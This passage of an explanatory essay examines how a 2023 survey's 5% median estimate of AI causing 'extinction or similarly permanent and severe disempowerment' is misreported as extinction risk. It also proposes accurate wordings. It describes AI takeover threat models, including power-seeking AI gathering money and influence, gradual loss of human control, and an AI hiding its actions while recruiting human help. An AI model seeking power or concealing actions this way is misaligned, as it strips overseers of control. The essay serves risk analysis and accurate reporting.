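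The rounding argument is weaker than it looks. When Karger and colleagues asked the graduates about extinction from any cause, the median was exactly 5%, but with the examples and the "1 in X" format it fell to 1 in 15 million. Many graduates probably had no settled number and were swayed by the format, rather than rounding a tiny number up to 5%. AI researchers may be less suggestible, but nobody has run the same test on them. The reply is stronger for the high answers, since a researcher who writes 50% is clearly not describing a risk as small as a lightning strike. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

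An extinction-only version of the ESPAI question would have the same problem, because it would still ask people to put a percentage on something most of them consider unlikely. It would be better to ask each respondent the combined question, then ask how likely it is that everyone dies if such a catastrophe happens. The second answer could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so respondents would not have to distinguish between very small probabilities. Multiplying the two answers would give each person's estimate for extinction, which could never exceed their combined estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar in 2026, when it calculated how much of each respondent's estimate of the total risk of global catastrophe came from AI. The median expert's share was 67% if AI progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow.

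## Why the difference matters, and how to state the figure

### What disempowerment could mean

AI Impacts did not define "severe disempowerment of the human species" for its respondents, who had to imagine for themselves what it might involve.

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three things "disempowerment" can mean. In domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can make them do what they otherwise would not. In incapacitation, people lose the ability to build good lives, for instance by being cut off from food, shelter or one another. In disenfranchisement, humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilization.

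The survey's phrase is closest in meaning to disenfranchisement, because it concerns the species as a whole. Humans could lose all influence as a species and still live long, comfortable lives. In an interview with Fitch, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares humans with chimpanzees, which are fairly intelligent but live at the mercy of a more intelligent species. Some chimpanzees do well, but only for as long as humans allow it.

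Bales also mentions a case in which a small group uses AI to seize power over everyone else. A strict reading of the combined question excludes this case, since some humans would still be in charge. But a respondent who pictured a permanent worldwide dictatorship might well have counted it.

Humanity could lose control suddenly or slowly. In the usual argument for a sudden loss, as Bales summarizes it, AI systems with goals of their own might seek more money, technology and political influence because these are useful for almost any goal. They might succeed if they were numerous, more capable than people and already part of armies and economies. Bales doubts that AI will seek power so insatiably, and concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI.

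In the slower version, people lose power without any AI seizing it. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 ICML paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to people. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies can more easily ignore its citizens.

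Losses of human influence in one area can speed up losses in another. Economic power shapes political decisions and the stories people tell about their culture, and cultural change affects how people vote and spend. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, even if nobody intended it and no single step looked like a disaster.

### The case that the omission does little harm

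Philosophers who study existential catastrophe have long put extinction and permanent disempowerment in the same category. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) describes "terminal" risks, whose victims are "either annihilated or irreversibly crippled". For one person, that could mean death, permanent severe brain injury or life in prison.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) lists three kinds of existential catastrophe besides extinction. Humanity might survive but never develop its technology fully, develop it in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", or reach a good position and later ruin it. Bostrom considers all three comparable in seriousness to extinction. A comfortable but powerless humanity under AI rule would probably count as a flawed future.

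If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, at least 10^16 human lives (ten million billion) are still to come. The roughly eight billion people alive today are less than a millionth of that. So if the main harm of a catastrophe is the loss of a good future, whether the present generation also dies makes little difference to the total harm.

On this view, the important question is whether humanity can recover. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than that between peace and the smaller war, because the survivors of the smaller war could rebuild civilization. Permanent disempowerment leaves many more survivors than either war, but by definition they can't regain control.

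*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) uses a similar grouping: extinction, a permanent collapse of civilization, and an "unrecoverable dystopia". Ord told Fitch that extinction is the "most striking and most graspable" of these outcomes, which may be why headline writers prefer it.

AI Impacts largely agrees, saying in its FAQ that for many purposes the distinction between extinction and similarly bad outcomes isn't important. This is right for some decisions. A legislator deciding whether advanced AI deserves serious attention doesn't need to know how a 5% risk divides between everyone dying and everyone permanently losing control.

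But treating extinction and disempowerment as equally bad is a moral judgment, and people can reasonably reject it. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, agrees that extinction is too narrow a definition of existential catastrophe, but points out that philosophers dispute how bad extinction would be. Some doubt that it is a great loss if future people never exist. Others care much more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness, and might prefer extinction to a permanent tyranny. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might prefer a comfortable life under AI rule to death. All of these people would want to know which outcome the researchers had in mind.

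### The case that it misleads

The simplest objection to a headline that gives a 5% chance of extinction is that AI Impacts never asked for the chance of extinction alone. This objection doesn't depend on any moral theory, so it holds even if extinction and disempowerment are equally bad. If a surgeon warns of a 5% risk of death or permanent coma, it is wrong to tell the patient's family that the risk of death is 5%, even if they care little about the difference.

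AI Impacts warns in the FAQ that simplifying the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead if many respondents had other catastrophes in mind. It adds that the effect may be larger than expected, because "extinction" may make people think of different causes than "disempowerment" does.

Extinction and disempowerment can have different causes, which call for different remedies. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Vermeer, 2025), a Scientific American opinion article from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, considers how AI might kill everyone. It recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting chemicals that heat the planet and watching more closely for pandemics. These measures could save many lives, but they would do nothing to keep people in charge of governments or companies.

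Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, study that second problem. They measure control by "decisive coalitions", the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. Suppose a board of five decides by majority vote, so any three members can pass a motion. If AI systems take two of the seats, the three humans can still pass a motion on their own. If AI systems take a third seat, the humans can't pass anything without AI support, and the AI members can always outvote them. The third replacement transfers control of the board, even though it looks no more dramatic than the first two.

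Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend tracking who belongs to such coalitions over time, and considering a minimum level of human participation in areas like military decisions and critical infrastructure. They also want organizations to check that they could return decisions to people if necessary, which requires keeping the relevant human expertise. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise argues that much of managing a gradual loss of control concerns how society adopts AI and whether people's economic needs are met.

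The causes of extinction and disempowerment overlap. In the pathway that paper models, AI displaces workers until people can't afford what they need to survive, so a gradual loss of control could also kill people. Bales adds that disenfranchisement would remove an important protection against extinction, since the people who now make most major decisions want humanity to continue. Research on making AI systems safe, which Vermeer also supports, could reduce both dangers. But a reader who hears only about extinction has little reason to think about who sits on the board.

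Shortening the estimate to "extinction" also changes which objections seem relevant. Vermeer begins by noting that AI researchers in surveys call extinction plausible, then examines whether AI could achieve "a complete wipeout of our species". Vermeer's team set aside lesser catastrophes, including the collapse of society. They started from the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for AI to eliminate, and looked for scenarios that would disprove it.

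Vermeer argues that nuclear war would probably leave some people alive, even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. His team found disease a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. A combination of engineered pathogens could come close to killing everyone, but AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. The team also found that a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

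Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for AI to cause human extinction. An AI system would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the necessary weapons or factories, get people to help while hiding its actions, and keep operating after society had collapsed.

Disempowerment requires much less than extinction. An AI system could rule people without aiming to kill them, and while still depending on them. Even a takeover by force could leave most people alive. The Netherlands, with a population of about nine million, surrendered in May 1940 soon after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed roughly a thousand people. If disempowerment happened gradually, people would hand over control willingly, so AI would not need to hide anything.

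Vermeer's argument is still a fair reply to people who predict extinction. The article also cites a 2023 public statement, which it misdates to 2024, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". That statement doesn't mention disempowerment. But the argument applies to only part of ESPAI's 5%, and nobody knows how large a part. It is also weaker against an AI that has already taken control, because such an AI could hunt for the last survivors over centuries.

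Some objections apply more to disempowerment than to extinction. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including the one from Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people steadily lose power. Mass unemployment or political unrest could disrupt AI development long before humans lost control for good. But this objection has little force against an engineered plague. A reader who knows only that researchers fear "extinction" can't tell which of these criticisms to take seriously.

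### The opposite mistake

The fact that the 5% isn't all extinction doesn't mean AI researchers aren't worried. Even if none of it were literal extinction, the median researcher would still be giving a 5% chance to a permanent loss of control about as severe as extinction.

Other answers from 2023 suggest concern. Grace and colleagues found that 70% of the 1,329 people who answered a question about AI safety research wanted society to give it a higher priority. When the survey described the problem of machines that do what people ask for rather than what those people want, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. These results are weaker evidence of fear about catastrophe than they may seem, because the survey's definition of safety research included making algorithms easier to understand, which many researchers would support for reasons unrelated to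 catastrophe.

The survey also found evidence of optimism. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Of 671 people asked about public concern over future AI risks, about 55% attributed it largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. But researchers can expect AI to turn out well and still see a real chance of disaster, and 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

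### Three accurate wordings

Replacing "extinction" with "doom" would not make the headlines more accurate, because people use "doom" for several different outcomes. The highest estimate in the Axios article is 99.99%, from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The lowest is from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Readers can't tell how much of that gap comes from disagreement about the future and how much from different definitions.

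"Existential catastrophe" is more precise for specialists, but it covers permanent collapses unrelated to disempowerment, and many readers will take "existential" to mean extinction. Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint that the word doesn't suit disasters that humanity survives.

A headline could instead read:

> Typical AI researcher sees 5% risk of human extinction or similar from AI

This has thirteen words, the same number as *New Scientist*'s headline about extinction. It keeps AI Impacts' own "or similar" and uses "typical" for the median. It leaves out the year, what the second outcome is, and the 10% median for loss of control. "Or disempowerment" would name the second outcome, but without "permanent and severe" some readers would think of something as mild as losing a job to a machine.

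With room for a full sentence, a reporter could write:

> In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.

This wording keeps the threshold for disempowerment and specifies the statistic. It still leaves out the higher loss-of-control result and the wide disagreement among respondents, and some readers will need "disempowerment" explained.

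The body of an article has space for the rest:

In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment could include a future where people survive but never regain control, and the survey did not ask about extinction alone. About 15% of the researchers contacted took part. The median estimate was 5% (mean 16%) for AI advances in general causing either outcome, and 10% (mean 19%) for a failure to control AI causing either outcome.

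The gap between the medians and means gives readers some idea of how much the researchers disagreed, and the last sentence discourages readers from treating either median as a forecast of extinction. The main drawback is that this version, at about 80 words, is too long for a headline or most social media posts, where many people will see the figure.
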